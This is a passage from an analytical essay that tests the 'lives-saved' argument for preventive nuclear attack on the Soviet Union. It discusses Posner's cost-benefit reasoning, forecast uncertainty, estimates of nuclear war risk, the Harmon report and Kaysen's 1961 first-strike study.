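Richard Posner, an American federal judge famous for applying economics to law, published the best-known calculation of this kind in December 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. In *Preventive War*, he argued that a threat need not be imminent to justify war, and that a rational government should compare the costs and benefits "to the nation".

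In Posner's example, there is a 0.5 chance that an enemy will attack after building up its forces, at a cost of 100 to the victim, so the expected cost is 50. Spending 15 on defence would reduce the expected cost of the attack to 20, for a total of 35. Striking now would cost 5 and remove the threat completely. Since 5 is less than 35, he concluded that the preventive war was "cost-justified".

In the notation above, N is 5, L is 100 and s is 1, so the break-even probability is 5%. With p at 50%, the attack easily passes the test. But an attack also has to save more lives than the best alternative, not just more than doing nothing. Posner's option of spending on defence cuts the advantage of attacking from 45 to 30, and a more effective defence might eliminate it.

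Posner's historical case was the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. He thought that if Britain and France had invaded Germany in response, Hitler would in all likelihood have fallen and the Second World War would not have happened. The blog Gondwanaland, in *Becker-Posner for Perpetual War*, replied that Saddam Hussein had survived a military defeat in 1991, and that nobody knows what an invasion of Germany would have set off. It also reran Posner's example on the assumption that governments underestimate the cost of war and overestimate its results. If the war costs 50 and removes none of the threat, attacking costs 70 against 35 for defence. (The 70 leaves out the 15 of defence spending that the victim would still need, so it should be 85.)

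Posner counted losses to one nation, whereas the lives-saved argument counts everyone's. Anderson (2004), in *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war*, raised this issue about the doctrine of preventive war in general, noting that even a thorough consequentialist has to know whose consequences matter. If a strike that Posner justified by its small losses to the attacker killed enough people in the enemy country, counting their deaths would reverse his verdict. But counting everyone can also strengthen the case for attack, because a later war between two nuclear powers might kill as many people on the enemy's side as on the attacker's, which would double L.

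Posner also raised the question of discounting. Governments often give future costs less weight because people prefer $100 now to $100 in ten years, but he was unsure whether this makes sense for harms that are not financial. If a government discounted deaths at 3% a year, 100 million deaths in twenty years would count as about 55 million today, and the break-even probability for a perfect attack that kills 10 million would rise from 10% to 18%. Advocates of the lives-saved argument treated a death in 1968 as exactly as bad as a death in 1948, which seems morally right and favours attacking.

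A commenter on another blog defended Posner by pointing out that he had referred readers to a fuller treatment by colleagues at the University of Chicago. This was almost certainly *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* by his son Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, which they circulated in April 2004 and published the next year. Posner and Sykes (2005) formally model a state's decision to use force against a "rogue" state. They conclude that, under certain conditions, it may be proper to widen the legal right of self-defence to cover what they call pre-emptive self-defence. Since that right is usually understood to cover imminent threats already, their extension takes in attacks that are preventive in the sense used here.

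Posner and Sykes ask what the law should allow, not whether a particular attack would save lives. Their conclusion also depends on conditions that are much harder to meet when the attack itself is nuclear.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Posner admitted that it is difficult to judge how likely a distant attack is or how much damage it would do, but he did not think this a compelling argument against preventive war. He was right that this uncertainty does not rule out every such war. A government that is uncertain about p still has to decide whether to attack, and a decision not to attack also relies on an estimate.

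Parentheticals' *Posner and Becker on Preventive War* (2004) tested how errors in the estimates could change the result. It raised the loss from a preventive war from 5 to 25, on the grounds that such a war would rarely cause only a twentieth of the loss from the attack it prevented. It kept the probability of that attack at 0.5 and the loss from it at 100, and assumed that each of the three figures could be wrong by 30% either way. Within those margins, the same best estimates are compatible with either choice. At one extreme, the expected loss is 24.5 from waiting and 32.5 from attacking. At the other, it is 84.5 from waiting and 17.5 from attacking.

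This overstates the difficulty in one way, because the calculation still favors attacking unless at least two of the three estimates are close to their worst values. But an error of 30% is tiny by the standards of war. Healy, a sociologist, observed in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* that two of the numbers needed for Iraq were the chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and the chance that he could deliver them to the United States, both of which had by then turned out to be approximately zero.

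Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are very rough. Martin Hellman, an engineer who applies the methods of reactor safety to nuclear deterrence, points out that a cooling pump either works or fails, while crises between states vary continuously in how dangerous they are, and much depends on how people behave. He nevertheless argues that estimates good only to one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. They can help decide whether the world can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely, since a yearly risk of one in a hundred million and a yearly risk of one in a hundred call for very different policies. They are much less useful for deciding whether to launch a preventive attack. If the yearly risk is between 0.2% and 2%, a range of only one order of magnitude, the risk over fifty years is between about 10% and 64%. At the low end, even an attack that was certain to work would cause about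 as many expected deaths as waiting, while at the high end, an attack with an even chance of starting a catastrophic war would cause fewer.

Caution does not settle the matter either, because waiting and attacking both have terrible worst outcomes. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when probabilities are very unclear, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. Suppose that p is 35%, that the attack has an 80% chance of working, and that R and L are both 100 million. Attacking has 30 million expected deaths and waiting has 35 million. If a cautious leader adds ten percentage points to both the chance of a later war and the chance that the attack fails, both totals rise by 10 million, so the difference stays the same.

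Caution favours waiting only if the estimates for an attack are less reliable than those for waiting. Ben-Haim, who studies decisions under severe uncertainty, argues that the option with the best estimated outcome may be the worse choice once one considers how wrong the estimates could be. The estimates for waiting cover decades of politics, so an advocate of attack might reply that they are the less reliable ones. But although an attack would take only days, its consequences for Europe, Soviet society and the climate would also last for decades.

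### The value of waiting

All of these comparisons treat waiting as a decision never to attack. A state that waits can look at new evidence and change its mind, so waiting is a better option than the basic formula implies.

Suppose that the later war would kill 100 million people and that an attack today would certainly work and would kill 10 million. An attack next year would also work, but would kill 15 million because the enemy will be stronger. Waiting a year carries a 1% risk of war in the meantime. It also brings a 50% chance of learning that no attack is needed. The expected deaths from waiting a year and then deciding are:

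- 1 million from the risk of war during the year (1% of 100 million);
- about 7.4 million from the attack next year, if it proves necessary (99% × 50% × 15 million).

The total is about 8.4 million expected deaths, compared with 10 million for attacking now. If the war really is coming in the other half of the cases, never attacking has about 50 million expected deaths, five times as many as attacking now. An attack can therefore easily pass the break-even test and still be the wrong choice this year.

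The advantage of waiting in this example is modest, and it depends on how quickly the opportunity is closing. Attacking now is better if an attack next year would kill more than about 18 million people, or if the chance of learning that no attack is needed is below about 39%. Advocates of attack in the late 1940s saw their situation roughly this way. They thought an attack would kill far more people once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and they did not expect to learn anything reassuring about Stalin. But they did not know when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Anyone who relied on General Groves's forecast would still have been waiting when it tested one in 1949.

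The economist John Quiggin argues that the errors in these estimates tend to run in one direction. According to Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, nobody can list all the possible outcomes of a poorly understood project, surprises are generally unpleasant, and so estimates of how it will turn out are usually too optimistic. He thinks this applies to war more than to waiting, because the consequences of waiting for a few months are easier to describe: the threat will get worse or it will fade. His example is the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003 instead of waiting for the United Nations inspectors to finish. Supporters of the invasion said that troops could not fight in summer or stay on standby in Kuwait for so long, which looked trivial beside what followed. (Quiggin also has an argument about general rules, which he makes in *Consequentialism for beginners*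 (2004).)

A commenter on Quiggin's post objected that his claim depends on which option one treats as the risky innovation. President Bush thought that the uncertainty lay in leaving Saddam Hussein in power. The objection has some force, particularly over decades. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) recommends that analysts include every class of scenario they can envision, because otherwise they will underestimate the risk. Someone who counts only deliberate Soviet aggression, and leaves out accidents and misunderstandings, will therefore make p too low. Quiggin's claim is more convincing for short delays, when a government can expect to learn something soon and the risk in the meantime is small.

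Another commenter gave a simpler reason for delay: a state can start a war later, but it cannot undo one it has started. Lawyers and economists call the ability to act later an option, and it is worth paying for. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators buy such an option when a harm is irreversible and they know little about how large or likely it is. A state facing a rising rival might spend money on better intelligence and better protection for its forces, which would make a later decision safer and better informed.

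Sunstein also recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. An advocate of preventive attack could cite this as readily as an opponent, since the later war would be a catastrophe too. Stern and Wiener note that after 2001 the Bush administration defended preventive war in almost the same words environmentalists had used to defend action on uncertain risks. Stern and Wiener propose counting the risks a precaution creates along with those it reduces, which here means N and R.

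### Invading the Moon

Two days after Posner's article appeared, Healy quoted a parody of it in *Invading the Moon* (2004). A satirical blogger called the Medium Lobster had put the probability of an attack from the Moon at five in a billion. Since such an attack might destroy the human race and pollute the solar system, he conservatively valued the damage at three trillion. He gave the expected cost as 1,500. Using up the Earth's nuclear weapons would cost 200, and the falling wreckage another 800, so the only rational course was to annihilate the Moon. (The product is really 15,000, which makes the case for annihilation even stronger.)

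The break-even probability, N/(sL), shrinks towards zero as the later war's death toll, L, grows. The lives-saved argument could therefore justify an attack on the slightest suspicion if the possible war were bad enough. This is a real problem because some nuclear wars would be that bad. If a later war could cause a nuclear winter that killed five billion people, a perfect attack that killed 10 million would break even at a probability of 0.2%. No historian or intelligence agency could tell a 0.2% chance of war from a 0.02% chance.

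Healy objects to the method itself, partly because Posner had admitted elsewhere that putting a price on very unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary, but did it anyway. He also objects that Posner treats the enemy as a passive risk, like bad weather, when the enemy is making its own calculations. If it expects a preventive attack, it may attack first, so p depends partly on what the state is known to be considering. A commenter replied that Posner had only used his numbers to show how someone could think about an imaginary case. That is a fair description of the example, but Posner's confidence about the Rhineland suggests that he thought the method would also work for real cases.

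The Medium Lobster's calculation also has a gap, because he gave a tiny probability of total disaster to waiting and none to blowing up the Moon. If a failed attack could bring the same disaster as the later war (R = L), and that disaster is enormous, then N hardly matters and the attack has fewer expected deaths only if p is greater than 1 − s. The size of the disaster cancels out, so the comparison depends on whether the disaster is more likely if the state waits or if it attacks. To recommend destroying the Moon, the Medium Lobster would have to put the chance that this would end life on Earth at less than five in a billion.

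## Whether the later war was really coming

Most of the people who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s thought a later war was almost certain. Von Neumann thought the only question was when, and Russell expected it. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons from 1949 until it collapsed in 1991, and it never went to war with the United States. That is strong evidence against the view that war was certain, but much weaker evidence against the view that it was fairly likely.

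### Forecasts of certain war

The best-known forecast of this kind came from C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Joseph Nye, who ran nuclear non-proliferation policy under President Carter, remembers it as a claim, made in 1960, that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty".

Snow said in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". He said the cause might be accident, folly or madness, but he did not say that the explosions would amount to a war.

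China did test a bomb in 1964. Snow's condition was only half met, because in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except underground ones. But the arms race continued, and no nuclear weapon has exploded outside a test since 1945.

Snow, arguing for arms control, described a choice between "a finite risk" and "a certainty of disaster", and said that a sane man would not hesitate. Von Neumann's case for war has the same form, with an attack in place of a treaty. Almost any alternative looks good next to certain disaster, so both arguments depend heavily on the disaster being certain, which neither man could establish.

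Later forecasters made similar mistakes. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be twenty nuclear states within a decade, but today there are nine. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20% a year, or about 90% over ten years, but no such attack has happened.

American officials considered attacking two other states before they could build up nuclear forces. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that some of President Johnson's advisers wanted preventive attacks on China after its 1964 test. A committee Johnson appointed recommended every measure short of preventive action to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry urged President Clinton to bomb North Korea's nuclear sites, but Clinton refused. China and North Korea later built nuclear arsenals, and neither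 has used them.

### What the absence of war shows

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the yearly risk of nuclear war has been the same ever since 1945. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would be:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.2% | 85% |

The absence of nuclear war so far practically rules out a constant yearly risk of 10%, but it does not show that the risk was low. It is compatible with a risk of 2% a year, which would be very alarming.

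The same reasoning applies to the Soviet Union. If a pessimist in 1948 had put the chance of a later war at 95% and an optimist had put it at 20%, peace would have been sixteen times as likely on the optimist's estimate (80% against 5%), so the outcome would be a good reason to trust the optimist. If the pessimist had said 50%, peace would have been only 1.6 times as likely on the optimist's estimate (80% against 50%), and the outcome would be weak evidence. The lives-saved argument does not need the war to be more likely than not, so the record is compatible with a modest version of premise 1.

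Knowing why there was no war would help show whether one was really coming. Gavin, a historian, says that nobody knows, despite the confident claims of many theorists. He points out that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, even though that war happened and left millions of documents.

### Near misses

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet government agreed to withdraw the missiles in a compromise that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy told an aide soon afterwards that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years later, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than one in a hundred.

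Two men at the centre of the same crisis differed by a factor of more than thirty in their estimates of how dangerous it had been. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks one could argue for either figure. Neither man knew, when he made his estimate, that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo after American forces made it surface. Their disagreement makes it hard to be confident in anyone's estimate of the chance of a war ten years away.

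On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

These episodes support the case for attack, because they suggest that the risk of war was higher than the peaceful outcome implies. In the lives-saved argument, deaths count the same whether a war begins by design or by mistake. But Russell and von Neumann expected war to come from Soviet ambitions, not a false alarm, and the near misses give little support to that prediction. Governments can also make accidents less likely without attacking anyone, as Washington and Moscow tried to do when they set up a direct communications link in 1963.

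Nye adds that a near miss can make a later war less likely. He argues that the risk fell in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders in 1962. Some advocates of nuclear abolition argue that war must come sooner or later, just as someone who flips a coin ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one head. Nye objects that coin flips are independent, while human interactions are "more like loaded dice". His objection weakens any argument that assumes the yearly risk stays constant over many decades.

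### Estimates of the present risk

The highest recent estimate comes from David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) reported that he puts the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year, twice its level at the end of the twentieth century. He started from older estimates of 1% and raised them because arms control treaties have lapsed and a new arms race has begun. In an interview quoted by LADbible, he admitted that this was "not a rigorous estimate". At 2% a year, the chance of at least one war reaches 50% after about 35 years.

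In a much more careful study, the Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%.

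Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report by the forecasting platform's professional team, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Hellman, an engineer who applies risk analysis to deterrence, had earlier estimated the annual chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear use at 0.1% to 0.2%.

| Estimate | Event | Method | Approximate yearly risk |
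|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | One person's judgment, adjusting older figures | 2% |
| Open Nuclear Network, experts | At least 10 million deaths | Median of 110 forecasts | 0.25% |
| Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | Median of 41 forecasts | 0.05% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | Combined forecasts of a professional team | 0.35% |
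| Hellman | Nuclear use in a crisis like 1962 | Risk analysis | 0.1–0.2% |

The highest estimate, 2% a year, is forty times the lowest, 0.05%. Over fifty years, these come to about 64% and about 2.5%, so a government could justify or reject an attack by choosing which estimate to believe. The estimates differ partly because some rows include wars that kill fewer than ten million people and others don't. But experts disagree even when they answer the same question. Scouras describes a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked for the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

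Some widely quoted figures are shares of survey respondents who expect a war, not probabilities of one. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reported that 40 percent of the strategists and forecasters it surveyed foresaw another world war within ten years. The share could be that high even if the true chance of war were tiny.

None of these figures can be used directly as the probability of a later war in the lives-saved argument. Except for Hellman's and the Metaculus figure prompted by the war in Ukraine, they cover wars between any of the nine nuclear states. An attack on one adversary would remove only the risk from that adversary. If the total is 0.25% a year and one rivalry accounts for a third of it, the risk from that rivalry over fifty years is about 4%.

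### Why a would-be attacker's forecast is suspect

A government considering an attack is likely to make a worse forecast than a panel of outsiders, even if it has better intelligence.

A forecast of war has to judge what the enemy intends, and intelligence is much better at finding out what the enemy has. Silverstone told the Carnegie Council that advances in technology have not solved this problem, because a forecast depends on the leaders' long-term aims, their appetite for risk and how they make decisions. Even good spies may not help. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert notes that several senior figures in Saddam Hussein's regime, including division commanders, believed that Iraq had chemical weapons. He concludes that the United States could have had many well-placed informants in Iraq and still been wrong.

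When an enemy's intentions are unclear, military planners tend to assume the worst that its forces would allow. This is sensible when deciding how many aircraft to build, but it is a mistake when calculating expected deaths, which requires a probability rather than a worst case. According to Dipert, Eisenhower, unlike almost all his advisers, thought in 1953 that the Soviet Union could be deterred and was not bent on war. Dipert thinks events have proved Eisenhower right.

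Would-be attackers also have reasons to want a high estimate of the chance of war. Russell and von Neumann both hoped that defeating or subduing the Soviet Union would open the way to world government, so believing that war was inevitable suited their aims. Leaders who have to win support for an attack will also be tempted to describe a possible danger as certain. Silverstone finds that since the early 1990s American presidents have led public opinion towards preventive war, with little demand for it from the public or Congress.

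People who don't want war can have this bias too. Scouras suspects that some campaigners exaggerate nuclear dangers to strengthen the case for disarmament. Dipert, however, says that American intelligence has more often underestimated than overestimated the military potential of hostile states, citing the missiles in Cuba and the programmes of Libya and North Korea. But those were mistakes about weapons, and a government that underestimates an enemy's weapons can still overestimate its willingness to use them.

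Finally, forecasters overlook some possible outcomes. Quiggin claims that incomplete estimates tend to be too optimistic, but this does not favour the pessimists of 1948. As a commenter on his post explained, he means optimism about the option that the forecaster already prefers. Someone who prefers war will be too hopeful about the war and too gloomy about waiting, and Quiggin says that advocates of striking first do tend to overstate how bad waiting would be.

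Russell's answer at Westminster School assumed that Soviet policy would not change. Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union later fell out with China, and the Soviet government eventually collapsed from within. Nobody could have been expected to predict all this in 1948, but a forecaster could have allowed for changes he could not foresee. The actual outcome was closest to the division into two zones that Russell had thought unlikely.

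### Attacks that bring on the danger

Silverstone also examined preventive wars over 2,500 years, starting with Athens and Sparta. He found that in most cases the attacker ended up in greater danger, even if it won, because the attack deepened the rivalry and left the other side wanting revenge. He calls this the preventive war paradox.

He found only two cases in which the attacker escaped such a backlash. Rome destroyed Carthage completely in the Third Punic War. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site in 2007 and then let Syria's president know that it would keep quiet about the raid if he did.

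Silverstone also challenges Posner's example, the German reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. The French government was willing to push the Germans back, but only with British support. The British refused because they thought an attack would guarantee another great war, and they did not yet know what Hitler would do.

This example is a problem for both sides. A terrible war was coming in 1936, and a government that demanded near-certainty would have missed it. But nobody can know whether an attack would have prevented that war or only started it earlier. Silverstone's broader survey has a similar weakness, because hostility that follows an attack might have developed anyway. An advocate of nuclear attack might also claim Carthage as a precedent, because a country that no longer exists cannot take revenge, but the destruction of Carthage is a poor precedent for an argument about saving lives.

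### Certain costs and uncertain benefits

*Caplan's Pacifism*, a post on the blog Another Panacea, sets out the economist Bryan Caplan's general argument against war, which rests on this kind of uncertainty. He argues that the immediate costs of war are clearly awful, while its long-run benefits are highly uncertain. A war is justified only if its long-run benefits are substantially larger than its short-run costs, so before killing innocent people, one should be reasonably sure that it will have very good consequences.

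Uncertainty alone does not prove this, because a calculation of expected deaths already accounts for it. Caplan's conclusion depends on the word "substantially", which requires the benefits to exceed the costs by a margin. The best reason for a margin is that would-be attackers tend to overestimate the benefits, so an apparent advantage may not be real.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, replied with counterexamples. Pacifism might have been better for England in 1914, but probably not in 1939. Today it could doom Taiwan or Israel, and he predicted that tyrants would conquer neighbours who did not resist. Another Panacea argues that this is unfair to Caplan, because a country fighting off an invasion can often be reasonably sure that it is doing good, so Caplan's test would allow the war.

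Cowen's cases show that refusing to fight can also do harm that is hard to predict. But they are mostly about resisting an aggressor, and Britain went to war in 1939 only after Germany had invaded Poland. A state can accept Cowen's argument about resistance and still apply Caplan's test to a war it would start itself, against an enemy that might never attack.

### How good the evidence would have to be

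Dipert thinks some preventive wars could pass any reasonable test. He imagines a violent neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. No police will help. You learn that the neighbour now has a weapon that would kill all of you at once, but you cannot find out when he will use it. Dipert argues that you may attack first if your evidence is good enough, even though no attack is imminent.

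He also notes that governments once went to war in self-defence based on a hand-carried letter, possibly forged, that reported an attack on a distant border. If those wars were justified, he argues, a government with equally good evidence of a future attack should be allowed to act on it. On this view, imminence matters mainly because evidence usually improves as an attack gets closer.

This seems right as far as it goes. If a government knew that an enemy would attack in two years, and that fighting now would save many lives, the two-year gap would be a poor reason to wait. But Dipert's own conditions are hard to meet. The evidence of the enemy's hostility and weapons must be overwhelming and "all but certain", and "somewhat likely" is never enough. The government must also have good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right before. If it cannot persuade friendly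 countries that have their own intelligence, Dipert counts that as strong evidence that it has not met the standard. He suggests an accuracy of about 90%, based on computer simulations of repeated conflict.

Even when each step in the case for attack is very likely to be true, the whole case is less likely. If it depends on four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

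A nuclear attack would need better evidence than the wars Dipert has in mind. In his main example, striking first kills few people on either side. A nuclear attack is certain to kill a great many, so a mistaken one is a catastrophe by itself. The test of past accuracy is also almost impossible to pass. No war between two nuclear-armed states has involved nuclear weapons, so nobody has a record of predicting one correctly. Superforecasters, who have the best records on other questions, give probabilities nowhere near certainty.

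An act consequentialist could object that none of this matters if the probability of a later war is above the break-even point. That is correct in principle, but the probability has to be corrected for bias first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the break-even probability is 30% and that would-be attackers overestimate the chance of war by a factor of three. Their estimate would then have to exceed 90% for the corrected probability to exceed 30%. If a less reliable attack raised the break-even probability to 60%, no estimate would be high enough. So consequentialists have reason, on their own terms, to demand something close to Dipert's standard.

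In practice, the evidence would probably have to show that the enemy had decided to attack and would not be deterred by the threat of retaliation, not just that it was hostile and growing stronger. A case that met this standard would look much more like pre-emption than like the attack Russell and von Neumann discussed. In 1948 the coup in Czechoslovakia and the pressure on Berlin were good evidence that the Soviet government would take territory when the risk was low, but poor evidence that it meant to fight the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs.

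## Whether the attack would work and how many it would kill

Even if the pessimists were right that a war with the Soviet Union was coming, an attack would have saved lives only if it killed far fewer people than the later war (premise 2) and prevented that war (premise 3). In the notation used earlier, N had to be small and s had to be large. Russell thought in 1948 that both conditions held, but the American officers planning the war were much less hopeful.

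### Bombs and bombers, 1945 to 1949

Lackey, using numbers from the historian David Rosenberg, says the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. These numbers match the American government's own count, published in 1994 in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The only serious competing count is in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which gives higher figures for every year.

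| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. All the American bombs of 1948 together had a little more than one megaton. Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, recalls seeing fighter-bombers in Okinawa in 1959 that each carried a single 1.1-megaton bomb.

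The bombs also had to reach their targets, and Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have dropped them, was in poor shape. Deaile (2015) writes in *The SAC Mentality* that many of its best mechanics left for civilian jobs after the war. Commanders tried to make up for the shortage by training crew members to do each other's jobs, and as a result few did any job well. By 1948 crews were dropping practice bombs farther and farther from the target. Lackey adds that nearly half the force failed to take off in exercises in 1947.

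General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late in 1948 and ordered every available bomber to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. "Not one airplane, not one crew, completed the mission as briefed," he recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He may have exaggerated. The command's own history is less damning, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, but one group still did badly. Six of its fifteen bombers turned back and radar faults stopped three more from "bombing" the city, which left six, even though no one was shooting at them.

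### The Harmon report

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to know what an atomic offensive would achieve if it succeeded. They assigned the question to six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assessed a plan to bomb seventy Soviet target areas in about thirty days. They estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the target cities and injure another 4 million. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though the Soviet Union could recover. The government would not surrender, and most of the population would rally to it. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but shortages, especially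 of fuel, would weaken them later.

All of this assumed that every bomb would arrive, because the committee's instructions left the chances of delivery to a separate study.

Lackey concludes that a preventive war in 1948 could only have produced a "massacre of the innocents in Russia" and then a Soviet occupation of continental Western Europe. American planners expected much the same. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Joint Chiefs wrote the committee's finding into the emergency war plan they approved in December 1949. Under that plan, the Western allies would lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back onto the continent in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. The fragmentary Soviet evidence that survives suggests that Soviet planners pictured the war the same way.

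The Harmon report doesn't settle what a preventive attack would have done, because the plan it assessed was for a war that the Soviet Union had started. Surprise might have got more bombers through. An attacker who mainly wanted to stop the Soviet bomb would also have aimed at laboratories and reactors rather than oil refineries and factories, but would have needed to know where the laboratories and reactors were. The CIA is unlikely to have had a complete list, since the Soviet test of August 1949 came several years earlier than the agency had thought probable.

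Harmon's committee also favored using the bomb early if war came, because it thought this would greatly lower Allied casualties. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) notes that the officers who drew up one plan in 1947 regarded the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus.

### What the early figures do to the argument

Lackey's facts rule out the short war Russell hoped for, but it is less clear whether they defeat the lives-saved argument. Suppose the bombing killed 2.7 million people and the fighting in Europe and Asia killed another 10 million, an invented figure that may well be too low. N would then be about 13 million.

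For the later war, there is an official estimate in a secret 1958 study described by Burr (2023), a historian at the National Security Archive. It put the deaths from a hypothetical all-out war in 1961 at 50 million Americans and 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. N would be about 5% of that total, so someone who foresaw such a war in 1948 could fairly have said that the early war would kill far fewer people.

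The argument fails at premise 3. The bombing would have left the Soviet government in power, at war with America, and in control of Western Europe's factories and scientists. It would have delayed the Soviet bomb, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented the Soviets from building one. If the attack had a one in five chance of removing the threat, it would have broken even only if the probability of a later war was about 26%. If the chance was below about one in twenty, even a certain later war would not have justified the attack.

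An attack in 1953 would have had a better chance of crippling the Soviet nuclear programme than one in 1948. By then the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could hardly deliver them to America. But the Soviet Union already had some bombs it could have hidden, and it could still have invaded Western Europe. Hydrogen bombs were also arriving, and Burr writes that by the mid-1950s they had made deaths in the scores of millions certain in any such war.

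### Kaysen's first strike

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to hand East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin. The Western powers had troops in the city and had promised to defend it, but they could not have won a conventional battle there. If a small force failed to reopen the routes, the next step might be nuclear war.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, thought the existing war plan was monstrous. He pointed out in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that it would kill 37% of the Soviet population if only the forces on alert took part and 54% if all of them did. These figures covered only the first 72 hours, and he suspected they were too low. The plan also called for striking China, even if China was not in the war. Kaysen asked whether this was an appropriate reply to the defeat of three divisions in Germany. An attack on that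 scale could not be hidden, so Soviet retaliation was inevitable.

He sketched a much smaller first strike, limited at first to the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten Soviet cities to discourage retaliation. This would not strictly have been a preventive attack, because American and Soviet troops would already have been fighting. But his sketch is a rare official estimate of what a first strike might do when the United States had a huge lead.

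| Attack | Soviet deaths | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Small strike, no retaliation | About 0.5 to 1 million | None |
| Small strike, a few megatons then hit American cities | About 0.5 to 1 million | 5 to 13 million |
| Existing plan, alert forces only | 37% of the population, about 80 million | At least 16 million casualties |
| Existing plan, all forces | 54% of the population, over 100 million | At least 16 million casualties |

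Kaysen wrote that "in thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill." The American figure for the small strike is so high because a few large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago.

He did not claim to know which outcome would follow. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet force could survive and reach its targets. The Americans might not have found every missile site, and submarines might be at sea. He admitted that he could only speculate about whether the Soviet government would respond to American threats by sparing American cities. He thought there was "a fair probability" of substantial success, but he gave no number.

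That missing number matters more than any of the ones he gave. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the small strike has a 30% chance of complete success, a 40% chance of letting through a few weapons that kill 9 million Americans, and a 30% chance of failing completely and leading to an all-out war that kills 250 million. Including the million who die in the strike itself, the expected deaths come to about 80 million, of which 75 million come from the chance of complete failure. If that chance falls to 10% and the chance of success rises to 50%, the total drops to about 30 million. If the later war that the strike is meant to prevent would also kill 250 million, the strike lowers expected deaths only if that war's probability is above about 32% in the first case and 12% in the second.

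Complete success is hard to achieve. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of forty targets, the chance of destroying them all is only about 13%. Destroying 38 of the 40 would be a great success in an ordinary war, but here the remaining two could kill several times as many people as the attack had.

### How the idea was received

At a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961, officers briefed President Kennedy on a possible surprise attack on the Soviet Union. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that the assumptions behind the findings might be faulty (The American Prospect, 1994).

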